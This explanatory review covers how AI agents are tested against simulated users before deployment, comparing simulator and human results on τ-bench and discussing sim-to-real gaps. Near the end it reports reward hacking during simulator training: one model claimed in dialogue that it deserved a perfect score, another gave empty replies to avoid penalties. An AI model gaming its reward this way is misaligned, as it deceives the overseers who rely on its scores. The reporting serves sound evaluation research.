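# Rehearsing AI agents in simulation before live deployment: what it can and cannot reveal about real-world behaviour

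## How an AI agent is rehearsed in simulation

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by talking to people, calling software tools, or both. It might rebook a flight, take a patient's history or repair a fault in a program. Before an agent does this for real people, its developers often test it in a simulation. A second language model plays the customer or patient, and mock tools and records stand in for the real ones. These rehearsals are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, and if the agent cancels the wrong order, no real order is affected. However, the results depend on the simulation as well as the agent, so the agent may behave differently once it works with real people and software.

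### The parts, and one task from start to finish

A rehearsal involves an agent, a simulated user, simulated tools and records, and a scorer. The agent has the same instructions it would have in live use. The simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the person the agent deals with and starts with a goal the agent cannot see. The agent can consult and change the simulated tools and records. The scorer turns the finished run into a number. Researchers call one complete run, from the first message to the end, a rollout, and they call the number the reward, which training is meant to increase.

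*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) includes two such rehearsals for customer service, one in an online shop and one at an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders, all invented. The agent gets a document of company rules and 15 tools, seven of which change the records. OpenAI's GPT-4 plays the customer, following a short written instruction that the agent never sees. The simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls.

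In one task, the simulated customer is instructed to play Yusuf Rossi, who has just received an order of five items. Rossi wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlighting, Rossi will accept a keyboard with no backlight. Rossi is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go. Company rules allow the agent to call the exchange tool only once per order, so it has to collect all the items into one list first. The rules also require the agent to remind the customer to check that the list is complete.

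Yao and colleagues publish the run in which GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, played the agent. Rossi opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges", declines to give an email address, and offers a name and postcode, which the agent looks up. Rossi then describes the keyboard. The agent fetches the order and the list of keyboards, finds the preferred model out of stock and offers two others. Rossi picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and the tool records a price difference of $3.17 in Rossi's favour. Rossi brings up the thermostat only after this. The agent finds a suitable one, gets a second confirmation and calls the tool again, but the tool returns an error because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered". The agent hands the case to a human colleague.

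The scorer compares the database at the end of the run with the one that the correct actions would have left. In Rossi's case, the correct action was a single call exchanging both items. The databases differ, so the reward is 0, however courteous the agent was. The reward is the product of two terms, each 0 or 1: whether the databases match, and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

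This only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction for each task, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the instruction until they found no ambiguity left. This makes the score objective, but it means that the simulated customers' wishes are fixed in advance. They acknowledge two other limits. An agent can score 1 even if it breaks a company rule by making the right change without first getting the customer's consent, and the simulated customer can make mistakes, such as forgetting part of the instruction or agreeing to the wrong lamp. When the researchers read 50 failed airline runs for each of four ways of prompting the simulated customer, they attributed 2% to 4% of the failures to the customer. That is reassuring, but it covers only failures. A simulated customer who is too patient or too clear can help an agent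 succeed, and reading failed runs won't reveal this. Measurements are needed to show how much the scores differ from those that real customers would produce.

Repeating a task shows how consistently an agent performs it. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the chance that k runs picked at random from the n were all successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Yao and colleagues average this chance over tasks and call the result pass^k. In their now-dated results, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. The actual figure is far higher because the agent passed some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. The score therefore depends a good deal on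 which tasks the designers choose.

### Why the user is part of the environment

In the theory of learning agents, the environment is whatever determines what the agent sees next. A robot's environment includes friction and gravity, while a service agent's is mainly the customer and the databases.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the user's role in the agent's environment. Here oₜ is the conversation up to and including the user's message number t, and aₜ is the agent's reply to it. The agent next sees oₜ₊₁, which consists of oₜ, aₜ and one new message from the user. Since oₜ and aₜ are already fixed, the probability of any particular oₜ₊₁ is the probability that this user responds to aₜ with that new message. Changing the user therefore changes the agent's environment, even if every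 tool and record stays the same.

If the agent handling Rossi's order had asked, before calling the tool, whether there was anything else to exchange, the next message would very likely have been about the thermostat, and the run could have ended well. Recorded conversations cannot replace a simulated user because they contain only what the customer said after the agent's actual reply, not what the customer would have said after a different one. Collecting more recordings is of limited help. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions one research group whose dialogue system had on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible states, at a time when a typical annotated collection held about a thousand dialogues.

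An agent's policy is its way of choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. Developers shape it in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply examples of good output and adjust the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries things without being given the right answer, each rollout receives a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more probable.

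Suh and colleagues used both methods in one set-up. They fine-tuned a language model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, to create a learned user, meaning a simulated user trained on what real people wrote. The more common kind is the role-played user, a general language model instructed to act as a person. The researchers trained assistants by reinforcement learning against one or the other, in conversations of at most five exchanges. Two other models scored each conversation out of 10, and the average score was the reward.

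Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase its reward in whatever environment the developers provide, so the system will use any regularity in the simulated user's behaviour that raises the reward. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues found this in flight-booking systems in the 2000s, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They fitted three statistical simulated users to the same 697 recorded dialogues and trained a booking system on each. Each system had to obtain four details (origin, destination, date and time), and it lost a point for every action and gained 20 for a complete booking. All three learned to open by asking for all four details at once. Hand-designed systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time, with good reason, since a real caller asked for everything at once may well give a muddled answer or hang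 up. The simulated callers did not react this way, so asking for everything at once did not reduce the reward.

The crudest of the three simulated users based its replies only on the system's last action. The system trained on it scored 129.9 when tested on it, on a scale that rewards details obtained and confirmed, but only 62.9 when tested on a more elaborate simulated user. It had learned to repeat a detail back to the caller and wait, because the crude simulated user often answered such remarks, but the more elaborate one mostly stayed silent. Systems trained on the two better simulated users still did well on the crude one. None of the trained systems spoke to a real person in these tests. The best hand-designed system scored 108.2, but it was tested with real callers, so its score is not directly comparable with theirs.

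Role-played users write far better sentences than those statistical programs did, but they can have a similar fault. Suh and colleagues describe them as predictable because they answer a given reply with nearly the same message every time, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An agent trained on predictable users practises only a narrow range of the conversations it will later have. In Suh and colleagues' test, people preferred the assistant trained on a learned user to the untrained one, but showed no clear preference between the untrained one and the one trained on a role-played user.

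Engineers call the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in reality the sim-to-real gap. A gain made in simulation transfers if it persists with real people or systems. Fidelity is how closely the simulation matches what it represents.

### Four uses and the evidence each one needs

How realistic a rehearsal needs to be depends on what its developers want from it. Finding faults requires the least realism, because a single rollout can show that a fault exists. GPT-4o's mistake with Rossi's order counts even if the simulated Rossi is unrealistic, because a real customer could easily mention two items one after the other. The finding is well supported if the situation could plausibly arise in live use and the fault recurs on a rerun, and better supported if engineers also find the fault in live records. It is much harder to show that an agent has no faults, because rollouts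 without faults cover only what the simulated users happened to do.

Developers choosing between two versions of an agent need the simulation to rank them correctly. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, use invented numbers to show that a simulator can do this and still misjudge how far apart the agents are. Suppose two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, but the first simulator makes the second agent look sixteen times as good as the first agent when it is only twice as good. To check whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, developers can test a set of agents with both simulated and real people and compare the two rankings. Two agents are too few, because a random guess would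 order them correctly half the time. The agents should also be about as similar as the ones the developers will choose between.

To forecast how often something will happen, a simulation must get the number itself right. In the example, only the second simulator comes close, and even it puts the weaker agent's success rate at one and a half times its true value. The simulation also needs the right mix of situations. τ-bench gives equal weight to each of its 115 shop tasks, while a real shop might get one request a hundred times a day and another once a year. Rare events are even harder to forecast. If an agent completes 115 independent runs without a certain error, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 2.6% (at 95% confidence), or 26,000 cases in a million conversations. Evidence that simulation can forecast such rates would come from comparing a forecast the developers wrote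 down before release with the rate they then counted in live traffic.

When an agent is trained in a simulation, a higher score there is almost no evidence that it will help real people more, because the score rises whether the agent has learned to help people or has learned the simulator's habits. Researchers need to test whether the agent does better with real people than it did before training. To attribute any difference to the simulator, they must also hold everything else constant. Suh and colleagues did this by changing only the simulated user and keeping the same starting model, judges and scoring guide.

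One very realistic simulator may not serve all four purposes. Bernard and Balog tested this in part and found several cases in which the simulator that behaved more like real users gave the worse estimate of an agent's performance. They conclude that a simulator for evaluation should predict performance, and that a simulator for training should behave as much like real users as possible. Experience in robotics gives some reason to doubt their conclusion about training.

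### Where the method comes from

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, introduced simulated users in the 1970s. Dialogue researchers adopted them a few decades later, as Bernard and Balog recount. *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* reports that engineers first proposed them to assess spoken dialogue systems, such as automatic booking lines, before public release, and have also used them to optimise these systems since the late 1990s. In one popular design, which *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes, the simulated user received a random goal at the start of each conversation, hidden from the system, and kept an agenda that it updated after every turn. The same work called the gap between simulated users and humans the major limitation of training systems this way. τ-bench also hides the user's goal from the system, but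 uses a language model instead of an agenda.

Roboticists had the same problem with physics and tried a different solution. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a camera image, using only images from a crude renderer and making no attempt at realism. For every image they chose new textures at random, many of them colour patterns no real table has, and varied the lights, the camera position and the number of stray objects. On 480 photographs of real tables the network was off by about 1.5 cm on average, close enough for a robot to grasp the object, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. This method, called domain randomisation, trains a system on simulations so varied that the real world falls within the range it has already handled.

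*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the practice of randomising simulators from images to mass, friction and time delays, and then to a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) still counts randomisation among the most common approaches. But He and Xu also report that randomising the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot. Randomising the remaining uncertainty helped only after the engineers had built a better model of the robot's actuators. Variation cannot correct an error that every version of the simulator shares. The same reasoning ought to apply to simulated people, since a hundred personas played by one over-polite language model may all be over-polite.

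In 2019, researchers extended the question to cooperation with people. Agents had by then beaten experts at Go and other games after practising mostly against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this works because those games are competitive. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent may expect 3 points and get 7 when the human blunders. In a cooperative game, the agent may expect 8 points from its partner's best move, but both players get only 1 if the human does something else.

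The researchers tested the argument in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and make onion soup. Some agents trained by self-play or within a population of other agents. Another trained with a model of a human player, whose moves the researchers treated as part of the environment. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained this model to imitate the players in some of those games, and used the rest to train a second human model, which they reserved for tests in simulation. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The self-play agents had learned habits that their human partners did not share. In one kitchen they used only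 the upper of two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they insisted on moving in one direction and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people had learned to work with an awkward partner, which the simulated human could not do. If so, the simulation made the self-play agents look worse than they were, the opposite of the error in the flight-booking experiments.

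Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model had helped only because it was erratic and pushed the agent into a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens. Later work has given this explanation more support. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, nearly all of which focus on varying the partner. They cite one exception, in which self-play over many generated kitchens was enough to produce an agent that cooperated well with people. They trained their own agent with varied partners in varied kitchens, and with 73 human players it scored higher than all five rival methods, although none of its training partners had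 learned from human play. The test with people used two kitchens, in a game with six possible actions.

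## Customer-service agents tested on simulated customers and on real people

Researchers can check a simulated customer directly by replacing it with a person and keeping the agent, tasks, tools and scorer the same. Apart from chance, any difference in the results then comes from the customer. Two groups did this with τ-bench, the benchmark that contains Yusuf Rossi's order. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States and compared them with 31 simulators (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). In both studies the agent generally did worse with people, but the size of the difference depended on the simulator, the task and the person.

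### How people and models played the same customers

Zhou and colleagues used all 165 of the benchmark's shop and airline tasks. Each participant read the instruction that the simulated customer would have received, then chatted in that role with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered the full set of tasks. Participants then completed a survey on whether the agent had completed the task and how the conversation had felt. The 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Of these, 27 were general-purpose and four had extra training to imitate users or human behaviour.

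A language model screened the human conversations and removed those in which the participant had played the role badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, six of which a researcher would have kept. If it tended to reject careless or difficult participants, those who remained were easier customers than the public, and the real gap may be wider than the measured one.

The researchers compared people and models on four dimensions of behaviour. The first, communication style, includes the length and politeness of messages. Of the messages people sent, 29.0% were three words or fewer, compared with only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite words such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

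Information pattern describes how much customers reveal and how early. It includes the share of their words that falls in the first two messages and the number of identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message. UserLM-8B, a small model trained on the user messages in WildChat to simulate users, produced 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

Clarification covers the questions customers ask and how sure they sound. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instruction was clear. UserLM-8B instead overused words of certainty, which appeared in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's.

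Error reaction covers annoyance, accusations and changes of plan. People were more likely to complain, while several models tended to suggest a different plan. GPT-4o did so in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

In one shop task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The person playing Johnson gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details. The agent couldn't find the account, so the person tried a user ID, and later replied "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. The person sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order at once. GPT-4o then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the agent, finishing in three messages.

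In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice and answered a request for confirmation with only "No". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to the one under discussion.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Its first four parts are the dimensions of behaviour. For each measure within a dimension, they took the simulator's average M and the human average H and computed a Dice score:

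Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The Dice score is 100 when the two averages are equal. For short messages, GPT-4o's average is 1.0 and the human average is 29.0, so the score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. The score is about 48 for politeness and about 67 for uncertainty. A dimension's score is the mean of its Dice scores.

The Dice score depends only on the ratio between the two averages. A simulator that does something twice as often as people, or half as often, always scores 67, whether the behaviour is common or very rare. The score also ignores differences between customers. If a few people in a hundred are furious and the rest are calm, a simulator whose customers are all mildly irritated could have the same average. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses a stricter test, which pairs 483 of the human conversations with simulated ones and checks whether the simulated ones fail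 on the same occasions and for the same reasons.

The fifth part is based on expected calibration error and compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers defined a task's difficulty as the agent's average success rate across all the simulators, and sorted the tasks by difficulty into five bins. In each bin, they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rate with one simulator and its rate with people. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks.

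Suppose there are 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard. On the easy ones, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the simulator and 75% with people. On the hard ones, it succeeds 20% of the time with the simulator and 30% with people. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The overall success rates are 62% and 57%, five points apart, because the two errors partly cancel out. Calibration error adds the sizes of both errors, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap, but it doesn't show whether the simulator made the tasks too easy or too hard.

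For the sixth part, models and people rated the same conversations using the survey. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the average absolute difference between the two sets, called the mean absolute error. The survey score is 100 × (1 − mean absolute error). The full index is the plain average of the six parts:

User-Sim Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + survey) / 6

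DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, had the highest index of any simulator in the study, at 76.0. This is the average of its six parts, which are 45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3. When the researchers compared the three human groups with one another, people scored 92.7 rather than 100 because groups of people also differ. The table gives the parts for people and four of the simulators.

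| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Survey | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.081 |
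| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 60.3 |

Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The parts of the index need to be read separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was among the worst at imitating people's behaviour, yet its calibration error was the same as that between groups of people. A developer would have forecast the agent's success rate on these tasks more accurately with it than with DeepSeek-V3.1, even though its index was almost 16 points lower. Bernard and Balog found the same kind of mismatch.

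### Success rates with simulated and real customers

The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people as customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail in 22.2% of runs, compared with 36.4% with people. Some other simulators inflated the success rate less. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulator, the inflation can't have exceeded about eight percentage points, because its calibration error was 0.081.

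Success rates were lower with the four specialised models than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, rather than to realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Seshadri and colleagues used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran all 115 tasks with different models playing the customer, keeping everything else the same. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Anyone comparing two agents' published scores therefore needs to know whether the same model played the customer in both tests.

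To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successes, from none to five, and took three from each level, 18 in all. They removed names and notes on character, so that Yusuf Rossi became "User b63" and was no longer described as detail-oriented. They then recruited nine groups of participants, most with about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

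Participants in the United States succeeded in 45.2% of runs. The simulated figure for the same tasks was 50.0%, because the study used equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

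This is compatible with the inflated overall success rate that Zhou and colleagues found. As in the invented example, a simulator can make hard tasks look too hard and still produce too high an overall success rate if it makes enough other tasks look too easy.

Part of the underestimate also comes from how the tasks were sorted. If the simulated success rate is 0%, any success with a person counts as an underestimate, and an overestimate is impossible. Five runs are too few to show that an agent can never complete a task, since an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to measure their simulated success rates, so some tasks in the bottom level would probably have done better on a rerun with the same simulator. At the top level, the bias is toward overestimates. The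 result for moderately difficult tasks is less prone to this problem because the error could have gone in either direction, but it rests on only three tasks.

There may also be a real effect. Because a role-played customer is so predictable, an agent that misunderstands it once is likely to misunderstand it again, while some real people may happen to use wording the agent handles correctly.

### Differences between groups of people

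Seshadri and colleagues divided their American participants, by self-reported race and dialect, into white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with the first group and 39.4% with the second. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI, use of AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group.

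The simulator was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 0.203 compared with 0.117. The overall success rate in simulation, 50.0%, was almost exactly right for one group but more than ten points too high for the other. A developer who saw only the simulated result could not have detected this difference.

The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. The 33.4% figure comes from only 22 people, so it is imprecise, but the difference at that age was statistically significant. Because race and dialect coincided in the two groups, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between them.

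It is also unclear what went wrong in the conversations. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, used polite words about equally often and took a similar number of turns. But the agent more often chose the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of runs, compared with 25.2% for the other group). An index built from average message length and politeness could rate a simulator as equally faithful to both groups and miss the difference in errors that mattered to them.

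Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of runs with participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, compared with 49.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration error was higher for all three countries, at 0.189 for India, 0.156 for Kenya and 0.176 for Nigeria, compared with 0.130 for the American participants.

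### Why simulated customers make the task easier

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes a mistake and seldom get frustrated. These differences in behaviour are well documented, but the experiment doesn't show which of them raised the success rate. Researchers would need to change one behaviour at a time to find out.

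Another test casts doubt on the explanation that simulated customers inflate agents' scores by revealing information too early. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending only on which simulator played the user. Revealing information too early was the simulators' most common fault, but the agent's pass rate was on average about four points lower in runs where this happened. The pass rate was higher in these runs for some combinations of simulator and task type and lower for others. When the simulated user strayed from its goal, the pass rate was about 52 points lower. These are comparisons between simulated runs, and some tasks may provoke more early disclosure than others, so they don't establish what would happen with real people. But they suggest that making simulated customers less forthcoming may not be enough to remove the inflation.

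People's own mistakes are another likely cause. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. The usual problems with people were ambiguity, misunderstanding or following only part of the instruction.

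Even the 40.0% is far above the 2% to 4% that Yao and colleagues attributed to the simulated customer when they read failed airline runs. The tasks and readers differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone. But it shows that the earlier figure is a poor guide to how often simulated customers cause failures in the shop tasks.

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own errors. Fixing those would be useful, but it would do little for customers who forget an item or misunderstand a question. An agent can often prevent the failures these mistakes cause by checking that it has the whole request, as the company's rules required in Rossi's case.

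### When customers disagree with the scorer

The second gap that Zhou and colleagues measured is between τ-bench's score and the customer's own judgement of success. The benchmark's scorer does not use the customer's opinion. In the runs with human customers, the customers judged about the same share successful whether τ-bench had failed the run (70.6%) or passed it (67%). They judged the other 33% of passed runs to have failed or only partly succeeded.

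Either the customer or the scorer can be wrong about whether a run succeeded. Customers did not have the scorer's list of correct actions, so an agent could exchange the wrong version of an item without the customer noticing. Later audits found errors in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench, and a wrong answer key would fail runs that the customer rightly considered successful. The benchmark also gives no credit for an acceptable solution that differs from its own.

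Refusals account for some of the disagreement. If company rules forbid a request and the agent declines it, the run can pass even though the customer got nothing. Customers could answer in the survey that their request failed because of a rule the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the runs with that answer passed. A developer can't tell from the reward of 0 or 1 whether a pass was a completed request or a refusal.

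The reward was also a poor measure of service quality. Customers rated passed and failed runs almost the same on efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again.

Asking a language model to fill in the survey instead introduces a different bias. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to the average for the models. When it rated the human conversations, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. Yet it was slightly less likely than the customers to judge the task complete. A developer who relied on its ratings would overestimate how pleasant people found the service.

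### Trying to repair the simulator by instruction

Zhou and colleagues tried to make customers simulated by GPT-5-mini less polite and less forthcoming. On 50 tasks, they instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after mistakes. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| | People | Standard instruction | New instruction |
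|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing course | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Error reaction score | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
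| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 (all tasks) | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. However, it showed too much uncertainty and expressed emotion less often, although the instruction had asked for frustration. The sharp fall in the error reaction score partly reflects how rare emotional messages were. If each conversation had about eight customer messages, 50 conversations would contain about 400, and the number of emotional messages would have fallen from about five to three. The increase in calibration error is more worrying because it concerns the success rates themselves. The researchers regard the test as small and don't rule out that better instructions could work.

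Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words no more than once or twice in a conversation. The success rate on their 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to the 45.2% for American participants. The simulator became a better match for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whose calibration error fell by 0.049, and for participants in India (0.062) and Kenya (0.042). It became a worse match for speakers of Standard American English, whose calibration error rose by 0.024, and for participants in Nigeria (0.010). Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, though with only five runs per task, some would probably have moved without the new instruction.

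Giving the simulated customer a nationality also had mixed results. When the researchers gave it a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai, calibration error for Indian participants fell by 0.079. The equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 0.086, and the one for Nigeria made almost no difference. The conversations contained no obvious cultural references that would explain these results.

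Automatic searches for better personas have had modest success so far. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports an index of 73.1 for its evolved personas in the airline tasks, compared with 67.5 for the standard simulator, and 74.3 in the shop tasks, compared with 72.0. The index for people was over 90.

### Limits of the two studies and the case for keeping simulators

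The participants in both studies were real people playing customers with invented orders, and they had nothing to lose if the agent made a mistake. Someone waiting for a real refund might read more carefully or lose patience sooner. Whether agents would do better or worse with real customers is unclear, so 63.6% is not an estimate of the agent's success in a real shop.

The measures of behaviour are also approximate, since most rely on matching words and patterns. The error reaction score counts signs of annoyance and changes of plan anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues checked one conclusion about style with a separate model that rates formality. It classed 70% of the standard simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

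Known errors in τ-bench's tasks affect the absolute success rates more than the comparisons between people and simulators, because both were given the same tasks. The results may not carry over to other fields, such as medicine or programming.

Each study also tested only one agent with real people. Zhou and colleagues ran five of the simulators with a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators' order on the index stayed largely the same, but no people talked to that agent. The studies therefore show that simulated success rates can be wrong, but they don't test whether simulators rank agents correctly. There is some reason to doubt that the index would reveal ranking errors. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four sets of tests for simulators all missed a simulated user's bias towards one agent, even though it changed the agents' ranks.

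Both groups still see a use for simulation. Zhou and colleagues value it for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. They recommend comparing agents widely with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same when people replace the simulator. This is much cheaper than repeating every run with people, and it provides the evidence about ranking that the two studies lack.

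Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and, where possible, checking the results with people from different backgrounds. If the simulators agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model, though the models may share a fault.

### Later simulators and the index

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace simulated customers' excessive cooperation to the way companies train chat models. After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, further training rewards it for being helpful, and it keeps an assistant's manner even when it plays someone else. The researchers therefore started with a version of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, that had not had this further training, and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chatbot logs, online discussions and film dialogue.

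Many of these sources did not describe the speakers, so the researchers generated descriptions of their roles and goals, using only the first 60% of each conversation so that the descriptions couldn't reveal how it ended. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of 23 tasks in imitating people, and trained the final model, Osim-8B, on the experts' best answers.

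The experts sometimes raised their reward without becoming more human. In one social role-play, an expert claimed in the dialogue that its relationship with the other character deserved a perfect score. Another learned to give short replies such as "I'm fine" when the judge deducted points for mistakes, because they contained little to criticise. The researchers added a penalty for the first habit and changed the scoring to discourage the second.

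Osim-8B scored 75.4 on the User-Sim Index, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1, although it was not trained on τ-bench's customer-service conversations. It reacted to the agent much as people do, with an error reaction score of 93.2 compared with 93.5 for humans. But its calibration error was 0.255, more than twice DeepSeek's, which means the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by about 25 percentage points on average.

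*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for a simulator trained partly to display difficult behaviour. Its runs had no survey answers, so the paper used an index with only the other five parts. On this five-part index, the paper's larger model scored 80.2, Osim-8B 80.4 and people 91.8. These scores are not comparable with the original 76.0, but the published parts for DeepSeek-V3.1 give it a five-part score of 76.4.

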